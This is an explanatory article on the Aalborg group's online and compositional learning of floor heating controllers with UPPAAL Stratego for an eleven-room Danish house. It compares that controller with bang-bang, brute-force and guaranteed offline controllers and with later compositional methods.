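# Kim Guldstrand Larsen's online and compositional learning of floor heating controllers

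## The house, its existing controller and the mathematical model

Floor heating warms a house with hot water that runs through pipes under the floors, and a controller opens and closes valves to direct the water to different rooms. In 2016, computer scientists Kim Guldstrand Larsen, Marius Mikučionis, Marco Muñiz, Jiří Srba and Jakob Haahr Taankvist of Aalborg University in Denmark published *Online and Compositional Learning of Controllers with Application to Floor Heating*. The paper presents a method for learning such a controller from a mathematical model of the house, and uses a real family house with eleven rooms as its case study.

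Larsen is best known for UPPAAL, a tool for checking models of systems where timing matters. The floor heating case came from Seluxit, a Danish home-automation company, through CASSTING, a research project that the European Union funded from 2013 to 2016. CASSTING applied game theory to systems with many interacting parts. In its project description on CORDIS, the EU's research database, the parts are players, their behaviour is a strategy and the specification is a winning condition. Here, the heating controller is one player and the house's doors, which people open and close as they please, are the other.

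### The house and its bang-bang controller

Each room has its own circuit of hot-water pipe, with a valve that is either open or closed. The valves are all in one room, so the pipes to remote rooms run under other rooms. Le Coënt, Fribourg and colleagues (2016) report in *Distributed Synthesis of State-Dependent Switching Control*, a separate study of the same house, that the heat is geothermal. A wireless sensor in each room reports the temperature every 15 minutes and sleeps in between to save energy. Any controller can therefore choose new valve settings only every 15 minutes, when the readings arrive.

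The occupants choose a target temperature for each room, which can change with the time of day. *Optimal Controller Synthesis with Application to Floor Heating* (Lux and Srba, 2018) gives an example profile in which the living rooms stay at 18 °C until 14:00 and then go to 22 °C. The bathrooms go up to 22 °C between 7:00 and 9:00, return to 20 °C and reach 23 °C in the afternoon. No heating system can follow a jump of four degrees exactly, so a good controller would have to start heating before the target changes.

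Seluxit's existing controller is a bang-bang controller. Every 15 minutes it compares each room's temperature reading with that room's target, opens the valve if the room is too cold, and closes it otherwise. It does not start heating a room in advance. The rule takes little computation and needs no model of the house, but it controls each of the eleven rooms separately, even though they affect one another.

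The most damaging link between the rooms is water pressure. The system can push a limited amount of water through the pipes, and when too many valves are open, the water circulates only in the shortest circuits. The living room has the longest circuit, and its temperature matters most to the owner. On a cold morning with every room below target, the bang-bang controller opens every valve, and the living room gets little or no water. Le Coënt and colleagues allow at most four open circuits at a time in their version of the problem.

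Doors are harder to deal with, because the house has no door sensors. Heat passes between two rooms faster when the door between them is open, but a controller can only infer whether it is open from how fast the temperatures on either side change. Heat also spreads through the pipes. The circuit for room 2 passes under rooms 3, 4, 5 and 6, so opening its valve slightly warms those rooms too. A bang-bang controller can therefore heat a room that a neighbour's pipe would soon have brought up to target.

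The rule doesn't use the weather forecast either. If a mild afternoon is coming, a room slightly below target at ten in the morning may need no hot water, but the controller will open the valve and the room may get too warm.

Engineers proposed the capacity-aware bang-bang controller to fix the pressure problem. At each decision it computes W_i (T^g_i − T_i)² for every room i, where T_i is the measured temperature, T^g_i the target and W_i the room's importance weight. It then opens the valves of rooms below target, in order from the largest number to the smallest, until the system reaches its capacity. An important room far below target gets water first, and the living room no longer gets less water merely because its pipe is long. But this controller still reacts only to current readings and has no information about doors, stray heat from pipes or tomorrow's weather.

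### The stochastic hybrid game

Improving on the existing controller requires a model that can predict the effect of a valve setting. In earlier work on home lighting control, a timed game was enough, which is a model with clocks, a controller and an opponent. A heating model must also include chance and continuously changing temperatures. The Aalborg group therefore modelled the house as a stochastic hybrid game, in which a controller and a random environment each switch modes while quantities such as temperature change continuously. Formally, the game is a tuple G = (C, U, X, F, δ).

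- C is the controller, with a finite set of modes. A mode is one setting of everything that it can switch, here one combination of open and closed valves, which makes 2^11 modes for the whole house.
- U is the environment, also with a finite set of modes. Here a mode is one combination of open and closed doors. The full model has eight doors and so 2^8 = 256 door modes.
- X is the set of continuous variables: the eleven room temperatures and the temperature outside.
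- F is a family of flow functions. F_{c,u}(τ, x) gives the values of the variables after a time τ, if they start at x and the valves stay in mode c and the doors in mode u.
- δ is a family of probability densities. If the present configuration is γ = (c, u, x), then δ_γ(τ, u′) is the density with which the environment switches to mode u′ after a delay τ.

The controller may change its mode only at multiples of P, the period between control decisions, which is 15 minutes in this work. The general definition does not restrict the environment in this way.

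A simple case is a single room with a heater and a window. The heater is either on or off, and can switch at 12:00, 12:15, 12:30 and so on. The window is either open or closed. In the group's example, it opens at a random time between 6:00 and 7:00 and closes at a random time between 7:00 and 8:00. Between these events, the temperature follows a smooth curve that depends on whether the heater is on and whether the window is open. A run of the game is one complete history of the heater, the window and the temperature.

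A strategy σ is a rule that gives the controller's next mode for each state of the system. Once a strategy is fixed, the only remaining uncertainty is chance, so any score D for runs has an expected value, E_σ,H(D). Here H is the horizon, which is how far ahead the controller looks when it learns a strategy. The control problem is to find the σ that minimizes this expected value.

The model treats doors rather crudely. The environment switches among all the door modes with equal probability at every period, whereas people tend to close the bedroom door at night and leave it open in the morning. The formal definition also lets a strategy depend on the full configuration, including the position of every door. Nobody measures the door positions in the real house, so a working controller has to make an assumption about them.

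### How the room temperatures change

The flow functions come from one differential equation per room:

dT_i/dt = Σ_j A^d_ij (T_j − T_i) + B_i (T_env − T_i) + Σ_j H^v_ij v_j

The left side is the rate at which the temperature of room i changes, in degrees per minute. The sum with A^d_ij is the heat exchanged with other rooms, which is proportional to the difference in temperature. The coefficient A^d_ij is large where heat passes easily and zero between rooms that exchange none. The superscript d is the door mode, so each combination of open and closed doors has its own matrix of coefficients. The term with B_i is the heat lost to the outside, where the temperature is T_env, or gained when the outside is warmer than the room.

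The last sum represents the heating, where v_j is 1 if valve j is open and 0 if it is closed, and H^v_ij is the warming that circuit j gives to room i. Most of a circuit's heat goes to its own room, but the coefficients are also positive for other rooms that its pipe passes under. The superscript v shows that the coefficients depend on the valve setting, which matters because of the water pressure. If the open valves together exceed the capacity, the coefficients for the long circuits change so that the rooms they serve get no heat. Changing a single valve can therefore considerably affect a room at the other end of the house.

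Suppose, with invented numbers, that a room is at 20 °C, its one neighbour is at 22 °C and the air outside is at 0 °C. With the door closed, A is 0.002 per minute and B is 0.0005. The room gains 0.004 degrees per minute from the neighbour and loses 0.010 to the outside, so with its valve closed it cools by about 0.09 degrees in a 15-minute period. Opening the door raises A to 0.006. The room then gains 0.012 degrees per minute from the neighbour, more than it loses to the outside, and slowly warms up without any hot water. If the target was 21 °C, the bang-bang controller would have the valve open in both cases.

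The equation has one temperature for each room and none for the floor, so the heating term drops to zero as soon as the valve closes. This simplification matters because a real floor stays warm for some time and keeps heating the room.

### The distance, a score for discomfort

To compare controllers the group needed a single number for how uncomfortable a run was. They call it the distance. Agesen, Larsen and colleagues, in *Toolchain for User-Centered Intelligent Floor Heating Control*, a follow-up paper, write it as

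D(τ) = ∫ Σ_i W_i (T_i(t) − T^g_i(t))² dt, with t running from 0 to τ.

The score is the squared gap between actual and target temperature, weighted by room and added up over time, and lower is better. Because the gap is squared, one hour at two degrees from the target counts as much as four hours at one degree. A room that is too warm scores as badly as one that is too cold by the same amount. The score is useful only for comparing controllers on the same house with the same weights, targets and weather.

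Suppose a living room has weight 3 and is one degree below its target, and a bedroom has weight 1 and is two degrees below. The living room contributes 3 × 1² = 3 and the bedroom 1 × 2² = 4, so the distance grows by 7 per minute, or 420 in an hour, if the temperatures stay the same.

Suppose further that there is only enough pressure to open one valve, and that opening it would warm either room by half a degree. The capacity-aware controller picks the bedroom because its present contribution is higher, and that contribution falls from 4 to 2.25, a drop of 1.75. Picking the living room would have lowered that room's contribution from 3 to 0.75, a larger drop of 2.25. So even within a single period, and with the pressure limit respected, the engineers' rule can open the wrong valve, because it ranks rooms by their present contribution and not by how much an open valve would reduce it. Finding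 the better valve requires predicting the room temperatures with the temperature equation.

### What UPPAAL Stratego does

The group searched for a strategy with UPPAAL Stratego, a tool from Aalborg University that computes control strategies from a model. It combines formal synthesis with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error, here in simulation). David, Jensen, Larsen, Mikučionis and Taankvist presented the tool in the 2015 paper *Uppaal Stratego*.

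In its full workflow, the tool first removes the probabilities and costs from the model. This leaves a game against an opponent who may make any move the model permits, however unlikely. UPPAAL Tiga, an older program within the tool, searches this game for a strategy that guarantees some property whatever the opponent does. Ideally it finds the most permissive such strategy, which lists for each state every action that preserves the guarantee. The tool then restores the probabilities and costs, simulates many runs in which the controller picks only from the listed actions, and learns which actions lead to the lowest expected cost. The learned strategy is near-optimal, and it keeps the guarantee because it uses only listed actions.

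In *SOS*, Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019) consider a cruise control problem in which a car follows another whose driver may brake or accelerate at will. The tool first computes a strategy that keeps the gap above a safe distance in every possible run, then learns to follow as closely as possible within that strategy. Even for this two-car problem, the output is a list of almost six million configurations.

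For the floor heating, the group used only the learning half of the tool. They asked it for a strategy with a low expected distance, without first requiring any guarantee, such as that every room stays between 18 and 22 °C. The 2016 paper reports no safety guarantee for the house, and Le Coënt and colleagues, who set out to supply one, call its method a heuristic with "no formal guarantees". The lack of a guarantee is easier to accept in a house than in a car, where a bad decision can cause a crash.

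The tool does not optimise energy use either. The distance has no term for hot water, so a strategy that holds every room at its target gets the best possible score, zero, however much water it uses. In the July slides *TAPAS*, Larsen (2016) lists the case as "energy- and comfort-optimal" floor heating, which goes further than the paper does. According to the abstract of *Comfort and Energy Optimization for Floor Heating Systems*, a later work on the same system, the earlier research had a single objective, the comfort of the users.

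## Learning a new short-term strategy every 15 minutes

Because of how UPPAAL Stratego learns, it cannot control the house's eleven valves in the simplest way, which would be to learn one strategy covering several days in advance and install it in the controller.

### How the tool learns from simulated runs

David, Jensen and colleagues describe the procedure in *On Time with Minimal Expected Cost!*. The tool starts with a strategy that picks every permitted action with equal probability. It simulates many runs under this strategy, calculates the cost of each and keeps only those with the lowest costs. It then shifts the probabilities towards the decisions the controller made in those runs.

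To check for progress, the tool makes a rule that always takes the most probable action under the new probabilities, and measures the rule's average cost on fresh runs. Then it begins another round. If several rounds in a row bring no improvement, it goes back to equal probabilities, since it may have settled on a mediocre strategy that small changes cannot improve. At the end, it returns the best rule it found.

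Temperature is continuous, so the tool cannot store a separate decision for every state. One of its learning methods, "splitting", builds a tree of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the room is above 21 °C. Each end point, or leaf, covers a range of states and holds a weight for each action. To divide a leaf, the tool halves the observed range of each variable and counts how often the controller chose each action in each half. It then splits the leaf on the variable whose two sets of counts differ most.

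Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 decisions from the best runs of a one-room heater fall into one leaf. In the colder half of the temperature range, the controller chose "on" 90 times and "off" 10 times. In the warmer half, it chose "on" 15 times and "off" 85 times. Splitting the same decisions by time of day gives 52 "on" and 48 "off" in the morning, and 53 "on" and 47 "off" in the afternoon. The tool treats each pair of counts as a point and measures the straight-line distance between the two points, which is about 106 for temperature and 1.4 for time of day. It therefore splits on temperature, and the colder leaf will favour heating.

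The floor heating group tested the tool's four learning methods on their one-room example, with a target of 21 °C. Switching the heater at random gave a discomfort score, called distance, of about 4,200 over 24 hours. The tool's "naive" method reduced this by about a third, to 2,750. The splitting method did better and kept the temperature close to the target, but it needed more processor time and memory than the other methods. Random switching is easy to beat, so these scores are mainly useful for comparing the learning methods.

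Other methods overtook splitting when the group added a variable that only counts the periods. Lengthening the strategy from three days to six doubled the time and memory needed for the same number of simulated runs, and it almost quadrupled the distance in the version with the counter. All these results are for a single heater that is either on or off.

Keeping only the best-scoring runs also biases the learning. A run may score well only because the window happened to stay closed, and a tool that learns from such runs overestimates how well its strategy will work. In *Teaching Stratego to Play Ball* (2019), Jaeger, Jensen and colleagues believe this bias explains why the older methods sometimes fail to improve with more training.

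They therefore added Q-learning to the tool. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the future cost of each action in each region of the state space. The tool starts with one region and splits a region whenever the estimated costs in its two halves differ.

Jaeger and colleagues tested the change on a slightly simplified version of the floor heating model. For valves 1 to 5, the best of the older methods had a median cost of 367 after 100 training runs, against 568 for Q-learning. After 10,000 runs, Q-learning did better, with 278 against 310. Q-learning is therefore the better choice only with enough training runs, and in 2016 the group had to use the older methods.

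### Why one complete strategy fails

With eleven valves, the controller has 2^11 = 2,048 modes to choose from in every period. Over two periods, there are 2,048² = 4,194,304 possible valve sequences. Over three days, or 288 periods, the number of possible sequences has 954 digits.

The tool can evaluate a decision only after trying it in simulation, preferably many times. David and colleagues used 2,000 runs per round of learning in their scheduling experiments. In the eleven-room house, that many runs could not cover every mode even once in the first period.

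Larsen and his colleagues found that the learned strategy gets much worse once there are more control options than simulated runs. For the full house, the tool produced sensible valve settings for only the first two periods, or half an hour. After that it fell back on its default of no heating, which would leave the house cold on a winter day.

More computing power would not fully solve the problem because, as Agesen and colleagues point out, the temperatures and the weather forecast cannot be determined far in advance. A strategy learned on Monday for the whole week would have to either rely on Monday's forecast for Friday or cover every kind of weather that Friday might bring.

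### Online synthesis

The group's solution was online synthesis, which means computing a new short-horizon strategy repeatedly while the system runs, from the latest sensor readings. The controller needs only one valve setting every 15 minutes, so the tool never has to work out the whole week. In the slides by Lux and Srba, the cycle runs as follows:

1. The controller collects the room temperatures, the target temperatures, the outside temperature and the weather forecast.
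2. It looks up the current state in the strategy that the tool learned during the previous period, and sets the valves to the mode it finds there.
3. The tool spends the rest of the period learning a new strategy from the latest information, ready for the next decision.

Formally, let γ_n be the configuration at the n-th decision and h the short horizon. The online strategy σ^O is then

σ^O(γ_{n−1}, γ_n) = σ^h(γ_n), where σ^h = argmin_σ E_σ,h(D), for runs that start in γ_{n−1}.

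In the second part, the tool learns a strategy by minimizing the expected distance D as before, but over only h periods and starting from the previous configuration. "Argmin" means the strategy that achieves the minimum, though in practice the tool finds only an approximation. In the first part, the controller applies the learned strategy to the present configuration.

The formula needs both configurations because learning takes time. Suppose readings arrive at 10:00 and 10:15. To have a strategy ready at 10:15, the tool must start from the 10:00 readings. In the meantime somebody may open a door, and a room may be half a degree colder at 10:15 than the model predicted. Unlike a fixed list of valve settings, a strategy covers many possible states, so the controller can look up the settings for the temperatures the sensors have just measured.

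Without door sensors, the controller can read only part of the configuration. According to Lux and Srba, the tool takes into account, among other things, how likely a door is to be open. A strategy therefore scores well in the simulated runs only if it does well on average over many door positions.

The best h is the longest horizon for which the tool can finish learning within one period. A longer horizon lets the controller plan further ahead, but each additional period multiplies the number of possible valve sequences. The controller can run indefinitely, since each strategy only has to last until the next one is ready.

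The group first tested online synthesis on the one-room example, with a horizon of five periods, or 75 minutes. In each round, they had the tool learn a strategy, simulated the room under it for 15 minutes and started the next round from the final state. Together, the rounds formed a three-day simulation. Learning took 4 to 8 seconds per round, far less than the 15 minutes available. All the learning methods came very close to the best strategy the tool had learned in advance for the full three days, which came from the computationally demanding splitting method. The choice of learning method therefore mattered much less when the tool had to look only 75 minutes ahead.

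This test was slightly easier than real operation because the simulation paused while the tool was learning. Each strategy therefore started from the current state rather than one 15 minutes old.

### Relation to model predictive control

The group presented online synthesis as an instance of model predictive control, an established engineering method in which a controller repeatedly predicts the near future with a model, picks the best plan, applies its first step and starts again. Agesen and colleagues distinguish the two more sharply, arguing that model predictive controllers usually cannot handle chance and need too much computation to make a decision every 15 minutes. But *End-to-End Heat-Pump Control Using UPPAAL Stratego*, a later paper on heating family houses, describes its own use of online synthesis as model predictive control with a stochastic model. The real difference is that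 a conventional controller finds its next step by solving an optimisation problem, which already takes a lot of computation for systems that mix switches and continuous quantities, whereas the Aalborg method learns what to do next from a limited number of simulated runs.

Learning takes less computation, but it doesn't guarantee an optimal result. The tool tries only a sample of the possibilities, so it may miss the best strategy even for the short horizon. And a series of perfect short-term strategies can still produce a poor result over several days.

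If a living room's target temperature rises from 18 °C to 22 °C at 14:00, a controller that looks 45 minutes ahead won't account for the change until 13:15. Before then, any heating above 18 °C only worsens its score. If the room needs three hours to warm up by four degrees, it will reach its target more than two hours late. A controller with a longer horizon could start heating earlier, causing some discomfort before 14:00 to avoid more of it afterwards.

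Agesen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Some goals, such as a combined score of 70% comfort and 30% energy savings, require looking several days ahead, which the tool could not do. They write that a chain of short-term strategies "may not necessarily achieve an optimal behaviour".

### The brute-force controller

If the horizon is short enough, a computer can try every possible sequence of control choices. The group built a brute-force controller to test how well this works. It is a tougher benchmark than the bang-bang controller because it uses the same model of the house as the learned controller.

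When the readings arrive, the brute-force controller picks a random combination of open and closed doors and assumes it is the true one. It then predicts the room temperatures at the next decision, 15 minutes later, with the valves as they are now. From those temperatures, it predicts the result of each of the 2,048 valve settings after another 15 minutes and selects the setting with the lowest distance. Like online synthesis, it uses the current period to prepare the next decision.

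With eleven valves, looking one period ahead means trying 2,048 combinations, which takes over 170 seconds and fits easily into the 15-minute period. Looking two periods ahead means trying 4,194,304. If the time grows in proportion, each decision would take about four days, and the computer would have to be almost 400 times faster to finish within 15 minutes. A third period would multiply the work by 2,048 again.

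The brute-force controller finds the best setting for the next period only if it guesses the door positions correctly. With 256 door modes, a random guess is nearly always at least partly wrong. Many wrong guesses do little harm, because a door between two equally warm rooms hardly matters. But the controller bases each decision on a single guess, while the learned strategy comes from many simulated runs with different door positions.

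### The five-room test

The group's first test on the house itself used only the left part, which has rooms 1 to 5 and four doors, giving 2^5 = 32 valve modes and 2^4 = 16 door modes. They limited the heating system's capacity to 50% so that a controller could not simply heat every cold room at once. UPPAAL Stratego learned strategies with a horizon of three periods, or 45 minutes, for which there are 32³ = 32,768 valve sequences. That is still a large number for a tool that learns from samples, but far fewer than for the full house.

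A program written in Matlab played the part of the house. Every 15 minutes it passed the room temperatures to a controller and received the valve settings for the next period. Each test covered three simulated days, or 288 decisions. There were five scenarios:

| Scenario | Room temperatures at the start | Weather outside |
|---|---|---|
| Stability, mild winter | At target | 2 to 5 °C, Aalborg airport, early February 2015 |
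| Stability, tough winter | At target | −10 to 6 °C, Aalborg airport, mid-February 2015 |
| Vacation, mild winter | At energy-saving level | Same as for the other mild winter scenario |
| Vacation, tough winter | At energy-saving level | Same as for the other tough winter scenario |
| Spring, stability | At target | Artificial daily curve from 12 to 26 °C |

In the stability scenarios, the controller has to hold the temperatures where they are. In the vacation scenarios, it has to warm the house as quickly as possible because a family is about to come home. In spring, the outside air is cooler than the rooms for most of the day but warmer than their target temperatures around its peak, so a controller that heats until the last moment will overshoot.

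The doors followed a fixed schedule based on the homeowner's habits, and none of the controllers had access to it. This made the test somewhat more realistic than the model the tool learned from, in which the doors opened and closed at random.

The learned controller had a lower distance than the bang-bang controller, the capacity-aware version and the brute-force controller in all five scenarios. The comparison with the brute-force controller is the most informative, because both controllers had the model of the house and differed only in how they used it.

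Even so, the test doesn't show how much of the advantage came from learning. The learned controller looked three periods ahead, while brute force looked only one. A two-period brute-force search would have been a fairer comparison. With five valves, it has 1,024 combinations, half as many as the eleven-valve search that took 170 seconds, so it would probably have been fast enough. The two controllers also treated the unknown door positions differently, so the advantage could come from looking further ahead, averaging over door positions, or both.

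The comparison with the two bang-bang controllers has a different weakness. The Matlab simulator and the model in UPPAAL Stratego used the same temperature equations, so apart from the doors, the group tested the tool on the same house it had learned in. Its predictions had no errors from badly estimated heat loss, sunshine through a window or a floor that stays warm after the valve closes. A bang-bang controller makes no predictions, so the model's accuracy doesn't affect it. The five-room scores therefore show what online synthesis can achieve when the model is right, and its lead could be smaller in a real house.

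## Splitting the eleven valves into two groups

Online synthesis worked well for five rooms, but the whole house has eleven valves, which allow 2^33, or about 8.6 billion, sequences over the same horizon of three periods. A few thousand simulated runs are too few to tell good sequences from bad ones, and the Aalborg group found that strategies learned this way were not good enough. Shortening the horizon would not help much, because two periods still allow about 4.2 million sequences, and a controller that looks only one period ahead can hardly plan at all.

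Larsen and colleagues used compositional synthesis, which splits the controls into groups and computes a strategy for each group while the others follow a known strategy. They put valves 1 to 5, which serve the left part of the house, in one group and valves 6 to 11 in the other. Over three periods, the five valves allow 2^15 = 32,768 sequences and the six valves allow 2^18 = 262,144. The total is about 29,000 times smaller than the number of sequences for all eleven valves at once.

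### How compositional synthesis works

The set of controller modes C is a product C_1 × C_2, where C_1 contains the settings of valves 1 to 5 and C_2 those of valves 6 to 11. A strategy for the whole house is a pair, σ(γ) = (σ_1(γ), σ_2(γ)). Each part may use the full configuration γ, including the temperatures of all eleven rooms, but sets only its own valves. The simulation still covers the whole house, including the heat that passes between the two halves.

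The general scheme has four steps:

1. Choose a starting strategy σ_1^0 for valves 1 to 5.
2. Build this strategy into the model, so that valves 1 to 5 follow a fixed rule, and learn a strategy σ_2^0 for valves 6 to 11.
3. Build σ_2^0 into the model instead, and learn a new strategy σ_1^1 for valves 1 to 5.
4. Keep alternating for a number of rounds, N, chosen in advance.

The second step computes σ_2^0 = argmin_σ E_σ,h(D) in the reduced game G↾σ_1^0. The reduced game is the original game G with σ_1^0 controlling valves 1 to 5, so only the other six are left to control.

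If the tool found the exact minimum each time, the expected distance would never rise from one step to the next, because each group could always keep its previous strategy. In practice the tool finds only an approximation, so another round may make the result slightly worse.

The group tested a simpler version. In every period, the tool first learned a strategy for valves 1 to 5 in a model where a bang-bang controller operated valves 6 to 11. It then learned a strategy for valves 6 to 11 in a second model, where valves 1 to 5 followed the first strategy.

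Because there is only a single pass, valves 6 to 11 get a strategy that fits what valves 1 to 5 will really do, while valves 1 to 5 get one that fits a bang-bang controller, which never operates the real valves. Relearning the strategy for valves 1 to 5 would correct this but take more time. The order happens to favour the living room, which is room 11.

### How alternating can settle on a poor choice

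The pipe to room 2 passes under room 6, so valve 2, which is in one group, also warms a room in the other. In the real house the effect is small, but an exaggerated version shows what can go wrong. Let rooms 2 and 6 both be one degree below target, and let room 6 count twice as much as room 2. In one period, valve 6 warms room 6 by one degree, while valve 2 warms both rooms by one degree. The weighted squared gaps at the end of the period then add up to:

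| | Valve 6 closed | Valve 6 open |
|---|---|---|
| Valve 2 closed | 3 | 1 |
| Valve 2 open | 0 | 2 |

The best choice is to open only valve 2, which brings both rooms exactly to target. But room 6 is too cold at the start, so the bang-bang controller opens valve 6. The tool then learns to leave valve 2 closed, because opening both valves would overheat room 6 and raise the score from 1 to 2. With valve 2 closed, it learns to keep valve 6 open, because closing both would raise the score from 1 to 3.

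Further rounds change nothing, because getting from 1 to 0 requires changing both valves at once and the method changes only one group at a time. If valve 6 had been closed at the start, the tool would have found the best choice immediately.

The Aalborg researchers call the method a heuristic with no guarantee of converging to the best overall strategy, and say its quality depends on the starting strategy, the number of rounds and the game itself. The risk should be smallest when the two groups of valves hardly affect each other, but in this house they interact through the doors, the pipes and above all the shared water pressure.

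### Dividing the heating capacity

If the plan for each group could use the heating system's full capacity, the group whose plan was learned first could take most of the water and leave too little for the other. The controller therefore limits each half of the house to a share of the capacity and recalculates the shares every period, in proportion to the distance in each half. If the left half has a distance of 10 and the right half 30, the right half may use up to three quarters of the capacity, and its share shrinks as its rooms warm up.

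This rule has the same weakness as the capacity-aware bang-bang controller: the half with more discomfort is not always the half where more water would help most.

It can also work against planning ahead. If the living room is at its target at 13:45 and the target will rise by four degrees at 14:00, the room's current discomfort is zero. The tool's 45-minute lookahead favours heating early, but the right half may have little capacity to do so.

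### Results for the whole house

The group tested the compositional controller in a simulator with all eleven rooms and eight doors, using the same five scenarios as in the five-room test. It provided better comfort than the bang-bang controller now in the house and comfort comparable to the brute-force controller. It also computed its decisions about ten times faster than brute force, which needs over 170 seconds per decision. This suggests the compositional controller needs around 17 seconds.

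The compositional controller had a slightly higher distance than brute force in the two vacation scenarios and the stability scenario with a tough winter. The group attributes this to the house needing as much heat as possible in these cases, which leaves little risk of overshooting and little to gain from looking further ahead. In the other two scenarios, the mild winter and the spring, looking ahead can change the decision, and the compositional controller did slightly better. Both controllers involve chance, one in its simulated runs and the other in its guess about the doors, so some of these small differences may be luck.

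In the five-room test, where the tool learned all the valves together, it beat brute force in every scenario. In the full house it lost to brute force in three out of five, which suggests that splitting the valves hurts performance. Brute force looks less far ahead, but it compares all the settings of the eleven valves jointly, while the compositional controller never compares settings across both groups. When the house is cold and water is short, the most important decision is which rooms should get the water now, and a joint search is well suited to that.

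The spring scenario shows the benefit of the forecast most clearly. During the first 500 minutes, the outside temperature rises until it exceeds the rooms' targets. The compositional controller has the forecast for the next 45 minutes and closes the valves much earlier than the other controllers, so the rooms overshoot their targets less and the house uses less hot water.

The tenfold gain in speed matters little for this house, because brute force is already fast enough. But every additional valve doubles the work brute force has to do. With 13 valves a decision would take over 11 minutes, and with 14 it would take almost 23, which is too long. A compositional controller could handle a larger house by using more groups, although that would also create more interactions that it can get wrong.

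### A slower method with guarantees

A strategy with low expected discomfort can still let a room get far too cold now and then. Le Coënt, Fribourg and colleagues (2018), in *Compositional Synthesis of State-Dependent Switching Control*, set out to rule this out for the same house, with the same split into rooms 1 to 5 and rooms 6 to 11. Their method computes the whole controller in advance, working backwards from the temperatures it should reach:

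1. Start with a target range for every room, here 18 to 22 °C.
2. Lower the bottom of the range slightly, by 0.1 to 0.3 °C, and divide the enlarged range into small boxes by halving it for each room. A box is a set of temperature combinations, such as room 1 in its lower half and room 2 in its upper half.
3. For each box, search for a sequence of up to four valve settings that takes every temperature combination in the box into the original range.
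4. If every box has such a sequence, make the enlarged range the new target and start again.

Fifteen repetitions lowered the bottom of the range from 18 to 13.8 °C. If every room starts between 13.8 and 22 °C, the controller therefore needs at most 15 sequences of four periods, or 900 minutes, to bring all the rooms to between 18 and 22 °C. After that, the temperatures stay between 17.5 and 22.5 °C at every 15-minute reading.

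The method chooses valve settings for each half without using the other half's settings. When it searches for a sequence for rooms 1 to 5, it assumes that the temperatures in rooms 6 to 11 could be anywhere in their current range plus a margin of 0.5 °C, and accepts only sequences that work in all these cases. It searches for a sequence for rooms 6 to 11 in the same way. Each half's guarantee therefore relies on the other half staying within its margin. The proof avoids circular reasoning by going one reading at a time. If both halves are within their margins at one reading, both will be within them at the next.

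The researchers set the margin by hand. If it is too narrow, no sequence keeps the rooms inside it, and if it is too wide, the neighbouring temperatures are too uncertain for the method to prove that the rooms will return to their range.

Splitting greatly reduces the computation here too. The method allows at most two open circuits in each half, which leaves 16 modes for the five valves and 22 for the six. Trying every four-period sequence for every box then takes up to 17 million tests per repetition, compared with about 31 trillion for the whole house at once under the same limits. Even with the split, the computation took around 20 hours of processor time. According to Le Coënt and colleagues, all known methods that treat the house as a whole run out of computing resources.

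The split also weakens the guarantee, as their example of a two-room apartment shows. Treating both rooms together took 4 seconds and guaranteed a return to the target range within 300 minutes from temperatures as low as −35 °C. Treating them separately took 220 seconds and guaranteed a return within 400 minutes, but only from temperatures down to 12 °C. Splitting a problem this small is slower because each room's sequence has to work for every temperature the other room might have.

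### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee for the Danish house depends on the assumptions that the outdoor temperature is always 10 °C, that the heat exchange through each door is the average of its open-door and closed-door values, and that at most four heating circuits are open at a time, two in each half.

The outdoor temperature is the most questionable of these. A room at 20 °C loses three times as much heat when it is −10 °C outside, the lowest temperature in the Aalborg group's tough winter, as when it is 10 °C. Four open circuits may not be enough to replace that heat, and the proof does not cover this case.

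Le Coënt and colleagues tested their controller in simulations with changing weather, using the Aalborg group's spring scenario and a winter scenario that they had made five degrees warmer. In both, the rooms reached the target range and kept returning to it. These results are encouraging, but like the Aalborg group's evidence for its own controller, they come from simulations in a few kinds of weather.

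Agesen and colleagues, who work in the Aalborg group, argue that such approaches are not feasible because the method takes about 20 hours, whereas the heating system needs a decision every 15 minutes. As stated, the objection overlooks that the method is offline, so the 20 hours come before the controller is installed. Once running, the controller only has to find the box that contains the current temperatures and apply the stored sequence, which takes almost no time.

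A better version of the objection is that the 20-hour computation must be repeated whenever the target range, the assumed outdoor temperature or the estimated heat loss of a wall changes. One could prepare controllers for eight outdoor temperatures, from −10 to 25 °C in steps of five degrees, in about a week of processor time. But the guarantee for each would still assume constant weather, and switching between them would need a separate proof. The online method uses the new forecast in the next period.

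The two methods also serve different purposes. The guarantee doesn't distinguish between 18 °C and 22 °C, so a living room that stays at 18 °C all afternoon satisfies it even if the family has asked for 22 °C. A bathroom's afternoon target of 23 °C is outside the range. The Aalborg controller follows each room's target through the day but can't guarantee a minimum temperature. Following the targets is probably more useful when a family is at home. In an empty house in winter, the main concern is that no room gets too cold, so a guarantee would be more useful if it held for winter temperatures.

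### Guarantees for larger buildings

More recent methods also split the problem and give guarantees for more rooms, although on simpler models. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning for Discrete-Time Stochastic Control Systems* (Lavaei, Perez and colleagues, 2022) uses a ring of 20 rooms and learns a separate controller for each. During training, each controller plays against an opponent that sets the neighbouring rooms' temperatures as unfavourably as possible, so a controller that copes with these will also cope with the real ones. The method needs a limit on how strongly small changes in temperature can affect what happens next, but it doesn't need the temperature equations.

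Training took about five minutes. The aim was to keep every room between 17 and 18 °C for at least 45 minutes, and the researchers proved that the probability of success is at least 0.90. In a million simulated runs, the success rate was about 0.999.

Lavaei and colleagues' bound is below the simulated rate mainly because it includes an allowance for rounding temperatures to a grid. This allowance accounts for 9.6 percentage points of the gap, so a finer grid would bring the bound much closer to the simulated rate. Lavaei and colleagues call the bound conservative because it multiplies the success probabilities of all the rooms, but in their own figures the multiplication lowers it by only about 0.1 points.

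The example also suits the method unusually well. For the same difference in temperature, each room exchanges 400 times less heat with a neighbouring room than with the outside, so even the worst conditions in neighbouring rooms have little effect. In a house with open doors, preparing for those conditions would reduce comfort much more.

*Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) builds a simplified model of each room, with a limited number of temperature steps, and combines these into a model of the building. For a building with ten rooms and two heaters, this took 1.62 seconds, compared with 343 seconds for modelling the whole building at once. For rooms arranged in a ring, the compositional method handled 14 rooms in 36 seconds, while the whole-building method failed beyond ten. As in the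 two-room apartment, splitting did not help with the smallest problems, and the whole-building method was faster for a ring of six rooms.

These times are for coarse models. The ten-room comparison used six temperature steps of about 0.6 °C each, whereas the analysis of the method's accuracy used 190. The guarantee also covers only the mean temperature of each room over many possible runs, so a room could be too cold in some runs and too warm in others and still have a mean inside the safe range.

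## From the simulated house to occupied buildings

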